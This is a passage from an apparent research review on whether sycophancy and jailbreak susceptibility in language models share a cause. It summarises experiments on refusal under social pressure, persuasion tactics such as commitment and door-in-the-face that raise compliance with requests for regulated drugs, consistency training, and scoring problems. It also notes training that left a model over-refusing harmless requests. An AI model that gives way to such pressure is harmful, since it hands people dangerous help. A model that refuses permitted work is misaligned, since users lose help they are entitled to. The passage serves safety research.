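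Similarity on harmless prompts also predicted susceptibility, about as well as similarity on a typical category of harmful prompts. Helm and colleagues take this result, the most relevant one for sycophancy, as a sign of a general "behavioral posture". That would fit the view that one broad tendency affects both ordinary conversation and safety. But their harmless prompts resembled harmful requests in wording or style, so models may have differed mainly in how readily they refused them. In that case, the result would connect jailbreak resistance with over-refusal rather than with sycophancy.

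The same method could test the link directly if the probes were factual questions followed by an objection. The researchers would measure how similarly two models respond when a user disputes a correct answer, then check whether that similarity predicts their attack success rates better than capability and developer do. The test would be much broader than DuET-PD because Helm and colleagues' collection covers 24 providers, and the jailbreak half of the data already exists.

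## Does changing a model's sycophancy change its refusals?

Sycophancy and jailbreak susceptibility can be correlated across models without either affecting the other, because a developer's care over safety or a model's general ability can influence both. Researchers can rule out most of these explanations by changing how sycophantic a single model is and checking whether its refusals change too. The developer, pretraining data and model size stay the same, so they can't explain a change in refusals.

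But fine-tuning can weaken refusals on its own, so a fall in refusals after sycophantic training does not show that sycophancy caused it. The experiment needs a comparison model that went through similar training without becoming as sycophantic. It also has to change sycophancy without training refusals directly. Tan and colleagues retrained Llama 3.1 on both facts and safety questions, so their study cannot show whether changing sycophancy changes refusals.

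### Supplying sycophancy during training so that less remains

In *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?*, Wang and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind in September 2026. They used three Qwen3.5 base models, named 2B, 9B and 35B-A3B after their approximate size in billions of parameters.

They first looked for a pattern of internal activity that goes with sycophancy. Their tool was a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks a model's activity down into tens of thousands of patterns, called features, of which only a few are active at once. Each model answered 1,400 requests twice, once under instructions to please the user and once under instructions to judge independently. The requests came in equal numbers from seven areas: bad plans, appeals for emotional validation, false factual premises, faulty reasoning, questionable actions, biased judgements and harmful requests. For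 every feature the researchers calculated:

average difference = Σ (activity in the sycophantic answer − activity in the independent answer) ÷ 1,400

They kept the feature with the largest average difference. To check that it affected behaviour, they added it to the 2B model's activations as the model answered. Adding it made 87.7% of previously independent answers sycophantic, and subtracting it made 57.4% of previously sycophantic answers independent.

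The researchers then trained each model on 1,000 sycophantic answers mixed with 1,000 ordinary instruction examples. In some runs, they also added the feature to the model's activations throughout training and removed it before testing, a method they call compensatory feature injection. This left the models less sycophantic than ordinary training on the same data did. Adding the feature to a finished model makes it more sycophantic, so when the feature is present during training, the weights need to change less to produce sycophantic answers. Only those smaller weight changes remain once the feature is removed.

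Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a simplified equation:

learned sycophancy = (w × (target − β) + r × starting level) ÷ (w + r)

Here β is the amount of the feature supplied, w is how strongly training pulls the model towards the target, and r is how strongly the model resists change. Suppose the starting level is 0, the target is 10, w is 3 and r is 1. Ordinary training leaves the model at 7.5. If the researchers supply 4 units of the feature, the model learns only 4.5, and if they subtract 4 units, it learns 10.5.

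At modest strengths, the real models behaved as the equation predicts. 35B-A3B gave sycophantic replies to 86.3% of 400 test prompts after ordinary sycophantic training, compared with 32.8% when the feature was supplied during training. Subtracting the feature during training made all three models more sycophantic than ordinary training did.

### Less sycophancy, but no consistent gain in direct refusal

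The safety test used 296 clearly harmful requests. A judge model counted any usable help as compliance, even if the reply also contained a warning.

Direct refusal did not consistently rise or fall with sycophancy. In 35B-A3B, supplying the sycophancy feature lowered sycophancy by 53.5 percentage points compared with ordinary sycophantic training but raised direct refusal by only 1.7 points. In 2B, sycophancy fell by 43.0 points and direct refusal by 7.1. The 9B model also became much less sycophantic but refused slightly less. Training that increased sycophancy also had little effect on direct refusal, which stayed the same in 9B, rose slightly in 35B-A3B and fell modestly in 2B. Supplying a random feature could raise direct refusal as much as supplying the sycophancy feature.

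The single-tendency view predicts only a small change here. But one step of the argument for it assumes that every refusal is a disagreement with the user. If that were true, such large cuts in sycophancy should have produced some consistent improvement in refusals, so the assumption looks wrong for plain requests.

### A larger effect when the user adds pressure

Wang and colleagues then sent the same 296 requests with a short suffix that appealed to praise, trust, dependence or disappointment. The table compares the base models, the same models after ordinary sycophantic training, and selected versions trained with the feature supplied.

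| Model | Version | Direct refusal (%) | Refusal under pressure (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | Base | 41.9 | 65.2 |
| 2B | Sycophantic training | 41.9 | 57.4 |
| 2B | With feature supplied | 75.7 | 75.0 |
| 9B | Base | 87.2 | 90.9 |
| 9B | Sycophantic training | 78.4 | 65.5 |
| 9B | With feature supplied | 76.7 | 80.1 |
| 35B-A3B | Base | 88.9 | 91.9 |
| 35B-A3B | Sycophantic training | 80.4 | 64.2 |
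| 35B-A3B | With feature supplied | 85.8 | 90.5 |

Sycophantic training lowered refusal under pressure by 7.8 points in the 2B model, 25.3 in the 9B model and 27.7 in the 35B-A3B model. Direct refusal did not change in the 2B model, and it fell by only 8.8 points in the 9B model and 8.4 in the 35B-A3B model. If the training had weakened refusals in general, the two drops in each model should have been closer in size.

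The versions trained with the feature supplied refused more often under pressure than the ordinary sycophantic versions, by 17.6, 14.5 and 26.4 points. This reversed 95% of the drop caused by sycophantic training in 35B-A3B and 57% in 9B. Direct refusal changed by only +5.4 points in 35B-A3B and −1.7 points in 9B, so most of the benefit appeared under pressure.

The smallest model, 2B, does not fit this pattern. Its direct refusal rose by 33.8 points, almost twice the gain under pressure. The 7.1-point drop in direct refusal came from a different 2B version, trained with half as much of the feature.

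Wang and colleagues got a somewhat clearer picture by looking only at requests that both trained versions refused when asked plainly, and counting how often each version then gave harmful help under pressure. In 2B there were 119 such requests. Only the ordinary sycophantic version gave harmful help on 16 of them, and only the version with the feature supplied did on one. The version with the feature supplied gave harmful help less often in all three models, by 12.6 percentage points in 2B, 12.2 in 9B and 23.0 in 35B-A3B. So even the 2B model seems to have gained some resistance to pressure in addition to its general rise in refusals.

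### An intermediate view: linked only under social pressure

These results fit neither of the two main views very well, but they support an intermediate one. On this view, recognising and declining a harmful request is a separate ability that depends on refusal training. A tendency to please can override that ability, but only when the user's message triggers it, for example with praise or the prospect of disappointing someone. Sycophancy would then matter a good deal for persuasive jailbreaks, but very little for plain or encoded requests.

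The score to compare with sycophancy is then not the whole attack success rate but the drop in refusals under pressure:

refusal lost to pressure = direct refusal − refusal under pressure

Before any training, adding the pressure made all three base models refuse more often, so the measure was negative (−23.3, −3.7 and −3.0 points). This may be because the suffixes, which are requests not to refuse, marked the prompts as ones that an assistant would normally turn down. After sycophantic training, the measure was −15.5 points in 2B, +12.8 in 9B and +16.2 in 35B-A3B, so the pressure now made the two larger models refuse less often. That reversal is the best evidence for the intermediate view.

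### How far the experiment supports it

The experiment defined sycophancy broadly as pleasing the user, and the judge counted excessive flattery, approval-seeking and validation. No user objected to a correct answer, so the experiment could not compare how often the models abandon correct answers with how often they refuse. Flattery and agreement with false claims can have separate internal directions, so changing one does not necessarily change the other. The link between capitulation and refusal under pressure is still untested in these models.

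Harmful requests were also one of the seven areas used to find the feature, and complying with them counted as the sycophantic answer. The feature may therefore partly represent compliance with harmful requests. The sycophancy test has the same overlap, since 57 of its 400 prompts are harmful requests. This overlap should have made a link easier to find, which makes the weak results for direct refusal more striking and the recovery under pressure less convincing. Repeating the work with a feature found only from harmless requests would remove the problem.

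Every suffix also combined a social appeal with an instruction to answer directly, so sycophantic training might have made the models more likely to follow instructions rather than more responsive to social appeals. Testing a suffix that gave the instruction without the appeal would separate these two effects.

The results also depend on which versions were tested. For the direct test, Wang and colleagues chose how much of the feature to supply based on sycophancy and reply quality, not refusals. They describe the revised training recipes in the pressure test as exploratory, and those versions received two to six times as much of the feature as the ones in the direct test. Each comparison also used a single training seed, so it is unclear how much the results would vary if the same models were trained again, and the gains may be smaller in a fresh test.

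The most serious gap is in the comparison models. At high strengths, supplying a random feature reduced sycophancy in 35B-A3B as much as supplying the chosen one, or more, but the pressure test included no models trained with random features. Any large disturbance during training might have protected refusals by stopping the model from learning the sycophantic answers properly. The test also included no model trained on independent answers to the same requests, which would show how much fine-tuning alone reduces refusals.

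The loss of refusal under pressure is better established than the recovery. It appeared in all three models, did not depend on selecting a version, and was larger than the loss of direct refusal each time. But these were base models with 2,000 training examples, and a released assistant with thorough refusal training might lose much less.

### Training a model to ignore irrelevant text

Consistency training treats sycophancy and jailbreaks as the same kind of error. In both, a model responds well to a plain prompt but badly when the prompt includes extra text that shouldn't change its answer. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) trained models to respond to the longer prompt as they would to the plain one.

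They compared two variants. In bias-augmented consistency training, the model first answers the plain prompt, and the researchers then fine-tune it to give that same answer to the version with the extra text. Activation consistency training works on the model's internal activity instead. It makes the activity on the longer prompt resemble the original model's activity on the plain one, by minimising:

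loss = average of (activity on the longer prompt − original activity on the plain prompt)²

The average covers all layers of the model, but only the ending that the two prompts share. Neither variant requires anyone to write ideal answers, because both use the model's own answers.

For sycophancy, the extra text stated a user's preference for a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question. For jailbreaks, it included role-play, added strings of text and long lists of harmless requests that hid a harmful one. The table gives results for general-knowledge questions and one of two jailbreak tests.

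| Model | Avoided the user's wrong answer, before (%) | After output training (%) | After activation training (%) | Attack success, before (%) | After output training (%) | After activation training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9 | 61.7 | 64.0 | 54.4 | 2.1 | 16.9 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4 | 80.0 | 82.4 | 71.3 | 3.5 | 13.5 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1 | 74.0 | 73.3 | 88.8 | 33.7 | 72.4 |
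| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8 | 79.5 | 80.1 | 76.4 | 11.0 | 56.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0 | 89.2 | 86.7 | 67.8 | 2.9 | 52.2 |

Both variants helped with both problems, but this is weaker evidence for a common cause than it seems. One method can fix two unrelated faults, and Irpan and colleagues trained separate models for sycophancy and for jailbreaks without testing whether training on one improved the other. If the problems shared a single fault, we would also expect variants that reduce sycophancy equally to reduce jailbreaks by similar amounts. In Gemma 3 27B, the variants reduced sycophancy by 11.7 and 12.3 points, but output training lowered attack success by 65.4 points and activation training by only 20.1.

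Output training also made Gemini 2.5 Flash less likely to answer harmless requests that resembled harmful ones. It answered 98.1% of a set of these requests before jailbreak training and 73.1% after. Some of the fall in attack success may therefore come from over-refusal rather than from the model getting better at identifying which text to ignore.

A later version of the method trains the model on replies it writes during training. The model answers the prompt that contains the extra text, and a frozen copy given only the plain prompt scores each word of the reply. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, report that this training cut how often models chose a user's wrong answer from 15.4% to 8.1%, and cut the success rate of a fixed set of jailbreaks from 32–38% to at most 1%. They too trained against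 sycophancy and jailbreaks separately.

### Does training against one problem help with the other?

Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, ran the missing test on Gemma 3 27B, training the model against one problem and then measuring others. They measured sycophancy by how much a user's suggestion shifted the model's answers:

influence of the suggestion = share choosing the suggested wrong answer − share choosing it without the suggestion

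Output training on jailbreak examples alone, with none of sycophancy, reduced this influence to 42% of its original level. A new variant of the training method, which matches activity inside the model's feed-forward layers (the parts that process each word's representation separately), improved resistance to jailbreaks when the researchers used only sycophancy examples.

This is the most direct evidence so far that changing one behaviour can change the other. It counts against the strictest form of the separate-abilities view, under which training a model to ignore users' suggestions should not affect its refusals. But transfer depended on the variant, and the researchers tested only one model. The sycophancy test also placed the suggestion in the question, so it measured deference to a claim rather than capitulation.

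The shared element may also be something other than a tendency to please. Consistency training teaches a model to answer the underlying request as if the surrounding text were absent. That skill would help against both a user's opinion and a role-play script, which may contain no appeal to please anyone. Researchers could compare the two explanations by training a model to ignore social pressure on harmless questions, then testing it on persuasive and encoded jailbreaks. If only its resistance to persuasion improved, a weaker tendency to please would be the better explanation.

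Refusals can also change after training that has little to do with sycophancy. Gautam and colleagues tried to stop the same model from producing distressed-sounding replies after repeated rejection by a user. The training variants that work on the model's internal activity failed to do this and also made the model refuse fewer harmful requests. So a change in refusals after retraining does not by itself show that the trait the researchers meant to change was responsible.

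### Making models warmer

Another way to change sycophancy is to train a model to sound friendlier. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) did this with five models, including GPT-4o and two sizes of Llama 3.1. They had GPT-4o rewrite the replies in 1,617 real ChatGPT conversations to sound warmer while keeping the same content, then fine-tuned each model on the rewritten replies.

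When users stated a false belief, the warm models' error rate was 11 points higher than that of the original models. Not all of this increase is sycophancy, because the warm models' error rate was also 6.8 points higher on questions with no stated belief or emotion. Three models trained on cold, neutral rewrites of the same conversations did about as well as the original models or better, so the warm style of the training replies probably caused the extra errors, rather than fine-tuning itself.

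Training the models to be warm made them more sycophantic, but the warm and original models refused the plainly worded harmful requests in AdvBench at similar rates. A judge model decided whether each reply started to help or showed willingness to help. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, an earlier version of the paper, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) report that two of the researchers labelled a sample of 235 replies and that the judge agreed with each of them 91.9% of the time.

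By contrast, Cheung and Yang (2026), in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, found that three of four smaller models complied with many more harmful requests after fine-tuning on EmpatheticDialogues, a collection of conversations about feelings. They also tried the warm rewriting method from the earlier study and two methods of their own in which the users in the training conversations were blunt and sceptical. The table shows how each kind of training changed the share of 300 harmful requests that the models answered.

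| Model | Answered before training (%) | EmpatheticDialogues (points) | Warm rewrites (points) | Blunt users, original replies (points) | Blunt users, warm and calming replies (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 40.0 | +35.0 | +8.7 | −4.7 | +1.0 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 59.7 | +28.7 | −24.7 | −28.3 | −34.0 |
| SmolLM3 3B | 36.7 | +22.3 | +13.7 | −20.0 | +4.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 94.3 | −4.7 | −39.3 | −73.3 | −68.0 |

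The last three columns come from a second experiment, whose starting rates were up to 1.4 points higher. Each change is measured from its own starting rate. Cheung and Yang call these rates jailbreak success, but the requests were plain, so the test measures direct refusal.

The phrase "low agreeableness" in the title describes the users in the training conversations, not the models. The best-performing method changed only the users' messages and trained the models on the original replies. The results therefore do not show that a less agreeable model refuses more. Cheung and Yang did not measure sycophancy, so it is unknown whether the models that complied more had become more sycophantic.

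The paper suggests that warmth and compliance correspond to similar directions inside a model, so training for one increases the other. Its own measurements give this little support. Before fine-tuning, the cosine similarity between the two directions was 0.85 in Llama 3.1 but below 0.08 in the other three models, and only those three became more compliant after training on EmpatheticDialogues.

### Why the two warmth studies disagree

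The most likely explanation is the training data. Ibrahim and colleagues sorted their conversations into six types, including refusals, and sampled equally from each, partly to avoid teaching the models to stop refusing. Their warm models were therefore trained on many friendly refusals. Conversations about feelings, such as those in EmpatheticDialogues, contain few refusals. Consistent with this, training on the warm rewrites led to smaller increases than training on EmpatheticDialogues in Qwen2.5 and SmolLM3, and to a decrease in Mistral.

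Cheung and Yang also trained more aggressively. Their learning rate, which sets how far each step changes the model, was 20 times the rate used for the earlier study's open models. They trained for up to five passes through the data, compared with two for the warm models that Ibrahim and colleagues tested. Stronger training is more likely to weaken refusals, whatever the data contain. Cheung and Yang's models also had weaker refusals before fine-tuning. Llama 3.1 8B already answered 94.3% of the harmful requests, which left almost no room for an increase.

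Scoring may explain part of the difference. Cheung and Yang counted a reply as harmful if it contained none of about 30 stock refusal phrases. Under this rule, a warm reply that gently changes the subject would count as harmful, and one that apologises and then helps would count as a refusal. Warmth training changes how a model phrases things, so it could change the score even if the model gave no more help than before. The judge in the earlier study read the whole reply, which is more reliable here.

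Neither study settles whether warmth weakens refusals under social pressure. Cheung and Yang's second test included some persuasive attacks but pooled them with several other kinds. The intermediate view predicts that a warm model would refuse plain requests as often as before but give way more often when the user adds an emotional appeal. This is plausible given the results on factual tasks, where the warm models' extra errors rose from 7.4 to 11.9 points when users said they were sad. Running AdvBench with and without an emotional appeal on the warm, cold and original models would test the prediction directly.

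## Do the same tactics work on facts and on harmful requests?

Researchers can also test for a common cause without retraining the model. They can vary what the user says and check whether the tactics that get a model to abandon correct answers also get it to comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse.

This comparison has to be made model by model, because a tactic that works on one model and backfires on another can look useless on average. The natural measure is:

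effect of a tactic = rate of giving way with the tactic − rate with plain repetition

If researchers had this figure for every tactic, on both facts and harmful requests, they could check whether the same tactics work best on both in each model. The studies so far report only some of these figures.

### On facts, insisting works about as well as arguing

In the eight-model study by Yang and colleagues, models ended up endorsing the user's claim in 15.0% of conversations with plain repetition, 12.9% with an added fallacy and 13.2% with added emotional framing. For the same model and question, fallacies lowered the endorsement rate by 3.6 percentage points (95% interval 2.3 to 5.1) and emotional framing by 3.2 (1.9 to 4.6).

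Individual tactics differed a little more. Adoption was 17.4% when the user said that everyone else agreed, 16.5% when the user had already invested in the claim, and 15.9% when the user claimed expertise. It was lowest, at 9.1%, when the user said that the model either agreed or didn't care about helping. That ultimatum is the most open demand for approval on the list, so if models adopted claims to please the user, it should have been one of the strongest tactics.

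These rates pool every type of question, and personal choices account for just over half of adoptions. On simple facts, models held firm under all 13 conditions, so wording made no difference. The result therefore mostly reflects preferences and hard problems. The averages also hide some large reactions in individual models. Claude Sonnet 5 endorsed 85% of users' personal choices after the first push, but only 30% after the second if the user's mood had turned from joy to worry.

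DuET-PD reports a different pattern for some models. The table shows how often each tactic had changed a model's correct answer to a wrong one after three turns.

| Tactic | GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini (%) | Seven open models (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition only | 32.2 | 76.0 |
| Evidence | 40.9 | 74.0 |
| Logic | 40.3 | 73.4 |
| Authority | 40.2 | 76.0 |
| Expert opinion | 38.3 | 74.6 |
| Negative emotion | 34.7 | 65.9 |
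| Positive emotion | 34.1 | 65.8 |

Appeals to evidence, logic and authority gained about 8 points over repetition on the two OpenAI models but did no better on the open ones. Tan and colleagues suggest that the smaller open models have trouble processing elaborate arguments, and that bare assertion already persuades them. Emotional appeals gained about 2 points on the OpenAI models and lost about 10 on the open ones.

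Evidence also made the OpenAI models accept more valid corrections, by 7.7 points, close to its 8.7-point effect on false claims. The models seem to have responded to being given reasons, good or bad. This weakness differs from a tendency to please users, which emotional appeals should exploit better.

The table pools knowledge and safety questions, so it cannot show whether a tactic such as authority works equally well on both. Splitting the table by question type would be a useful first test.

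### The same tactic can help with one model and backfire on another

*Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (Huang, Kwak and An, 2026) tested six older models on 1,236 yes-or-no questions about general facts, medical research and hate speech. The researchers kept only questions that GPT-4o answered with at least 95% confidence. A simulated user then argued for the wrong answer over four turns, using repetition, logic, credibility or emotion. The researchers used the average result across these four appeals as a baseline, then added further strategies one at a time.

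Their robustness score is 100 minus the percentage of questions on which persuasion turned a correct answer into a wrong one. The table shows how four of the strategies changed this score, as an average across the three subjects calculated from the published rates. A negative number means the strategy made the model easier to persuade.

| Model | Baseline robustness (%) | Authority (points) | Politeness (points) | Statistics (points) | Low self-esteem (points) |
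|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 71.7 | −3.2 | −2.9 | −5.8 | −19.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 49.3 | −4.8 | +6.6 | +1.5 | +0.7 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 32.5 | −5.1 | +9.3 | +5.4 | −1.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 21.7 | −9.1 | −0.5 | −2.5 | −3.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 19.7 | +21.7 | +20.1 | +18.4 | +5.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3.5 | +0.3 | +12.7 | +14.2 | +0.2 |

Authority made four models easier to persuade and Mistral 7B much harder. The average effect over the six models is almost exactly zero, which doesn't describe most of them well. The self-esteem strategy, a system prompt that described the model as having low self-esteem, had a large effect only on GPT-4o-mini. An operator could set this prompt, but an ordinary user couldn't.

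Combining strategies did not reliably work better than using the strongest one alone, either. On general facts, a combination lowered GPT-4o-mini's robustness to 49.4%, compared with 64.5% for the strongest single strategy. Mistral 7B's robustness was 48.1% under the combination, but only 11.1% under the strongest single strategy. Asking models to state their confidence with each answer also had mixed effects. It made GPT-4o-mini 18.7 points less robust on average, but made Mistral 7B considerably more robust on general facts and medicine.

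These figures show that a tactic's effect on factual answers depends heavily on the model. They do not isolate what each strategy adds to repetition alone, because the baseline already mixes repetition with three kinds of argument.

### Persuasion and requests for regulated drugs

The largest body of evidence on harmful requests comes from *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026). The team ran 126,000 conversations in which a user asked Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini or Gemini 3 Flash, all with reasoning switched on, for help making a regulated substance. They tested seven principles of persuasion described by the psychologist Robert Cialdini, a member of the team, and paired each persuasive prompt with a neutral one of similar length, tone and context. They ran each combination of model, substance, principle and prompt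 type 500 times.

Average compliance rose from 35.3% with the neutral prompts to 51.3% with the persuasive ones.

| Principle | Neutral prompt (%) | Persuasive prompt (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment (consistency with earlier behaviour) | 47 | 83 | +36 |
| Unity (shared identity) | 23 | 45 | +22 |
| Social proof (what other people do) | 57 | 76 | +19 |
| Authority | 25 | 35 | +10 |
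| Scarcity | 54 | 63 | +9 |
| Liking | 19 | 26 | +7 |
| Reciprocity | 24 | 31 | +7 |

Compliance rose in all 21 combinations of model and principle, and the rise was statistically significant in 19. Commitment accounts for much of the average rise, which is about 12 points without it. Liking, which includes praise and is the principle closest to a tendency to please, was among the weakest. But Meincke and colleagues warn against reading the table as a ranking, because the effects depended on how they worded each principle.

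The seven prompts in the neutral column used no deliberate social pressure and asked the same models for the same substances, yet compliance ranged from 19% to 57%. The setting and format of a request therefore mattered more than any principle did. Some of what looks like susceptibility to persuasion may be a more general sensitivity to how a request is presented.

In Knowledge at Wharton's *How Basic Persuasion Can Bypass AI Safeguards*, Lennart Meincke says that people can "bypass protections with basic persuasion techniques". The experiment supports this for borderline requests. The team chose substances that models sometimes refused and sometimes helped with in a pilot, so the experiment provides little evidence about requests that models always refuse.

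An earlier experiment by the same group, with 28,000 conversations, found a larger effect on GPT-4o-mini, whose compliance rose from 33.4% to 72.1%. That model did not reason before answering, and it complied with the requests more readily. The newer models' written reasoning sometimes mentioned the flattery, but persuasion still increased compliance on average.

Meincke and colleagues think the effect comes both from human text, in which people defer to experts and favour their own group, and from training on human feedback, which rewards cooperation. Only the second source produces the trained tendency to please. Running the same prompts on base models would help separate the two sources, but base models refuse so little that the effect would be hard to measure.

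### Criticisms of the judging

Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, raises three problems with these results. First, GPT-5 mini judged the replies, although it was also one of the models tested. Second, the scoring gave half credit to replies that named ingredients but left out amounts, and counted them as not refused. Third, models differed in how readily they refused requests about the six substances. Under Jordan's screening rule, GPT-5 mini usually refused five of the six, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol, which the original study did not include, usually refused only one.

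The half credit is the most serious of these for a claim about safety. If persuasion moves a model from a refusal to a vague answer, measured compliance rises even though the user has gained little, so the increase in full, usable help could be smaller than 16 points. A judge that favours its own replies matters less, since it would inflate the neutral and persuasive scores alike and mostly cancel out in the difference. The judge's ratings correlated at about 0.73 with those of two human raters, which is good but leaves room for error on partly helpful replies. The uneven difficulty mainly limits how far the results extend, because persuasion can't raise compliance where a model already complies.

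Jordan also reports that commitment raised compliance from 26.2% to 86.1% in Gemini 3 Flash and from 32.7% to 65.8% in GPT-5 mini, but by only 15.9 points in Claude Haiku 4.5, where four other principles had larger effects. So the strongest tactic on harmful requests depends on the model too.

### Asking for less after a refusal

Jordan's own experiment tested the reverse of commitment. People who have just refused a large request are more likely to grant a smaller one, which psychologists call the door-in-the-face effect. In the original 1975 field experiment, it raised agreement from 16.7% to 50.0%. Jordan tried it on nine models in August 2026, using 60 requests and repeating each ten times per condition. A reply counted as compliance only if two judge models from other developers agreed that it complied.

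The model was asked for contentious opinions, not dangerous help. Each request was to name the one existing institution that best fitted a criticism, such as the advertising agency most complacent about its known problems. The larger request was for a more extreme judgement of the same kind.

| Model | Complied when asked directly (%) | Complied after a refused larger request (%) | Change (points) |
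|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 29.3 | 65.8 | +36.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 32.3 | +25.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 20.3 | 37.0 | +16.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.7 | 17.3 | +13.7 |
| GPT-5 mini | 46.0 | 51.2 | +5.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 14.2 | 12.0 | −2.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 58.8 | 43.3 | −15.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29.8 | 13.8 | −16.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.7 | 1.7 | −23.0 |

The changes were statistically significant for all models except GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash. Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro complied at similar rates when asked directly, so different baseline rates do not explain why the tactic had opposite effects on them.

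Jordan also opened some conversations with a large request on an unrelated topic, which the models usually refused too. On all nine models, compliance was higher after the related request than after the unrelated one, by 0.7 to 22.8 points. Backing down from a larger related request thus seems to raise compliance on all the models, while having just refused something makes some models more compliant and others less. A single overall compliance rate for each tactic would hide both effects.

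Opening with a harmless factual question lowered compliance in every model, by 17.8 points on average. GPT-5 mini's compliance fell from 46.0% to 11.5%. But the commitment tactic, which also begins with a request that the model grants, raised GPT-5 mini's compliance in the drug study. Granting an earlier request can apparently raise or lower compliance, depending on what the model helped with and what comes next.

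The gains did not carry over to prompts from public benchmarks. None of the six models complied significantly more after a larger request was refused, and Opus 5 complied 13.3 points less, though that drop could be chance. The prompts came from the harmless and controversial parts of the benchmarks. Jordan did not try the tactic on clearly harmful requests, so the experiment cannot show whether it works as a jailbreak.

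Changing what the user asked for had a far larger effect. Jordan took 265 refused requests for usable material, such as instructions, and had them rewritten as requests for an explanation of the same topic. Models then complied every time with 263 of them. Similarly, in the eight-model study, the type of question mattered much more than the pressure tactic. Jordan's result is also what good refusal training should produce, since an explanation is often less risky than ready-to-use material.

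### Why the contrast is not yet decisive

At first sight, these studies favour the separate-abilities view, because wording hardly affects factual answers and strongly affects refusals. Three tactics in the eight-model study have rough counterparts in the drug study:

| Tactic against an answer | Change from plain repetition (points) | Principle used on a harmful request | Change from a neutral prompt (points) |
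|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone else agrees | +2.4 | Social proof | +19 |
| User claims expertise | +0.9 | Authority | +10 |
| False claim that the model agreed earlier | −1.9 | Commitment | +36 |

However, the two columns of changes use different starting points. The comparison user was already insisting on the wrong answer in the eight-model study, but applied no deliberate pressure in the drug study. Adoption starts from zero by definition, and a user who claimed expertise raised it from there by 15.9 points, more than authority added in the drug study. The choice of comparison alone can therefore make the same tactic look useless or powerful.

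To make their results comparable with those on factual answers, Meincke and colleagues would have needed a control condition in which the user simply repeated the harmful request. If repetition alone raised compliance by 15 points, social tactics would add little, as with factual answers. An increase of only 2 points would mean that the tactics do more for harmful requests than for factual questions.

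The tactics match only loosely. For example, a false claim that the model agreed earlier differs from an earlier exchange in which it really did help. Three pairs are too few to tell whether the tactics rank in the same order for facts and harmful requests.

Only Gemini 3 Flash appears in both studies. It endorsed a wrong simple fact in 0.9% of conversations but complied with 86.1% of drug requests under the commitment tactic. The tests differed too much for this gap to be good evidence of separate abilities. The fact test ran with reasoning off and the drug test with it on, and the facts were easy, whereas Meincke and colleagues chose borderline requests. On the hardest logic puzzles, the same model adopted the user's answer 28.1% of the time.

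A better test would use the same tactics, models and reasoning setting for both facts and harmful requests, choosing items on which each model is about equally likely to give in. It would also include a neutral user and one who only repeats the request or claim. The large differences between models could then help show whether the two behaviours are linked. If appeals to authority made Mistral 7B firmer and Llama 3.3 70B more likely to give in on harmful requests as well as on facts, a shared response to authority would be the most natural explanation. If the pattern across models on harmful requests were unrelated to the pattern on facts, that would favour separate abilities, even if persuasion made models give in more often on both on average.

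## Why a flip rate and an attack success rate are hard to compare

A flip rate of 20% and an attack success rate of 20% can describe very different models, because the two rates are usually measured on different kinds of case, by different judges and with a different number of chances for the user. Some of these differences only raise or lower every model's score, which hardly affects a correlation across models, but the more serious ones change which models look worst.

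### Different starting points

A flip rate leaves out questions that the model first got wrong, whereas an attack success rate usually includes requests that the model would have granted without an attack. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines a jailbreak study in which 31% to 52% of the supposedly harmful requests, depending on the model, succeeded without an attack. Many of these requests were harmless, such as questions about using adult dating apps. Of the ten about political activities, only one clearly broke OpenAI's policy. Answering such harmless questions isn't wrong, but it still raises a model's attack success rate.

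A closer equivalent of the flip rate would be:

refusal flip rate = (requests refused plainly but granted under pressure) ÷ (all requests refused plainly)

Suppose a model helps with 10 of 100 harmful requests when asked plainly, and under pressure helps with the same 10 and 18 more. Its attack success rate is 28%, but its refusal flip rate is 20%, or 18 of the 90 requests it refused when asked plainly.

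Capitulation studies also differ in what they divide by. *Disentangling Robustness and Sycophancy in Multilingual LLMs* (Pokharel and Agrawal, 2026) challenged three models' answers in six languages. On questions about popular misconceptions, Llama 3.1 8B changed its answer in 64.6% of trials and Qwen2.5 7B in 49.8%. But they gave up a correct answer in almost the same share of all trials, 23.4% and 22.9%. Most of the gap between their overall change rates came from initially wrong answers, which models generally change more readily, as *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026) also found. The two models' flip rates were 48.6% and 35.3%.

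The flip rate is the best of these three measures for judging how well a model defends its correct answers. Its drawback is that each model is tested on a different set of questions, because only those it answered correctly count. A weaker model's set is probably easier.

A flip rate also counts changes in only one direction. Maple and colleagues instead subtract the rate of unsafe responses to plain requests from the rate under attack. The result was negative for three of the five larger models they tested, meaning the attacks made unsafe responses less common. A flip rate cannot be negative, and some of the flips it counts would have happened anyway. For example, a model that refuses a request nine times in ten may refuse it once and grant it the next time without any pressure. To measure the effect of pressure, researchers need to know how often the model changes its reply after a neutral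 message.

Even with good baselines, equal changes in percentage points may not mean equal effects. An alternative is to compare changes in log-odds:

log-odds = ln(p ÷ (1 − p))

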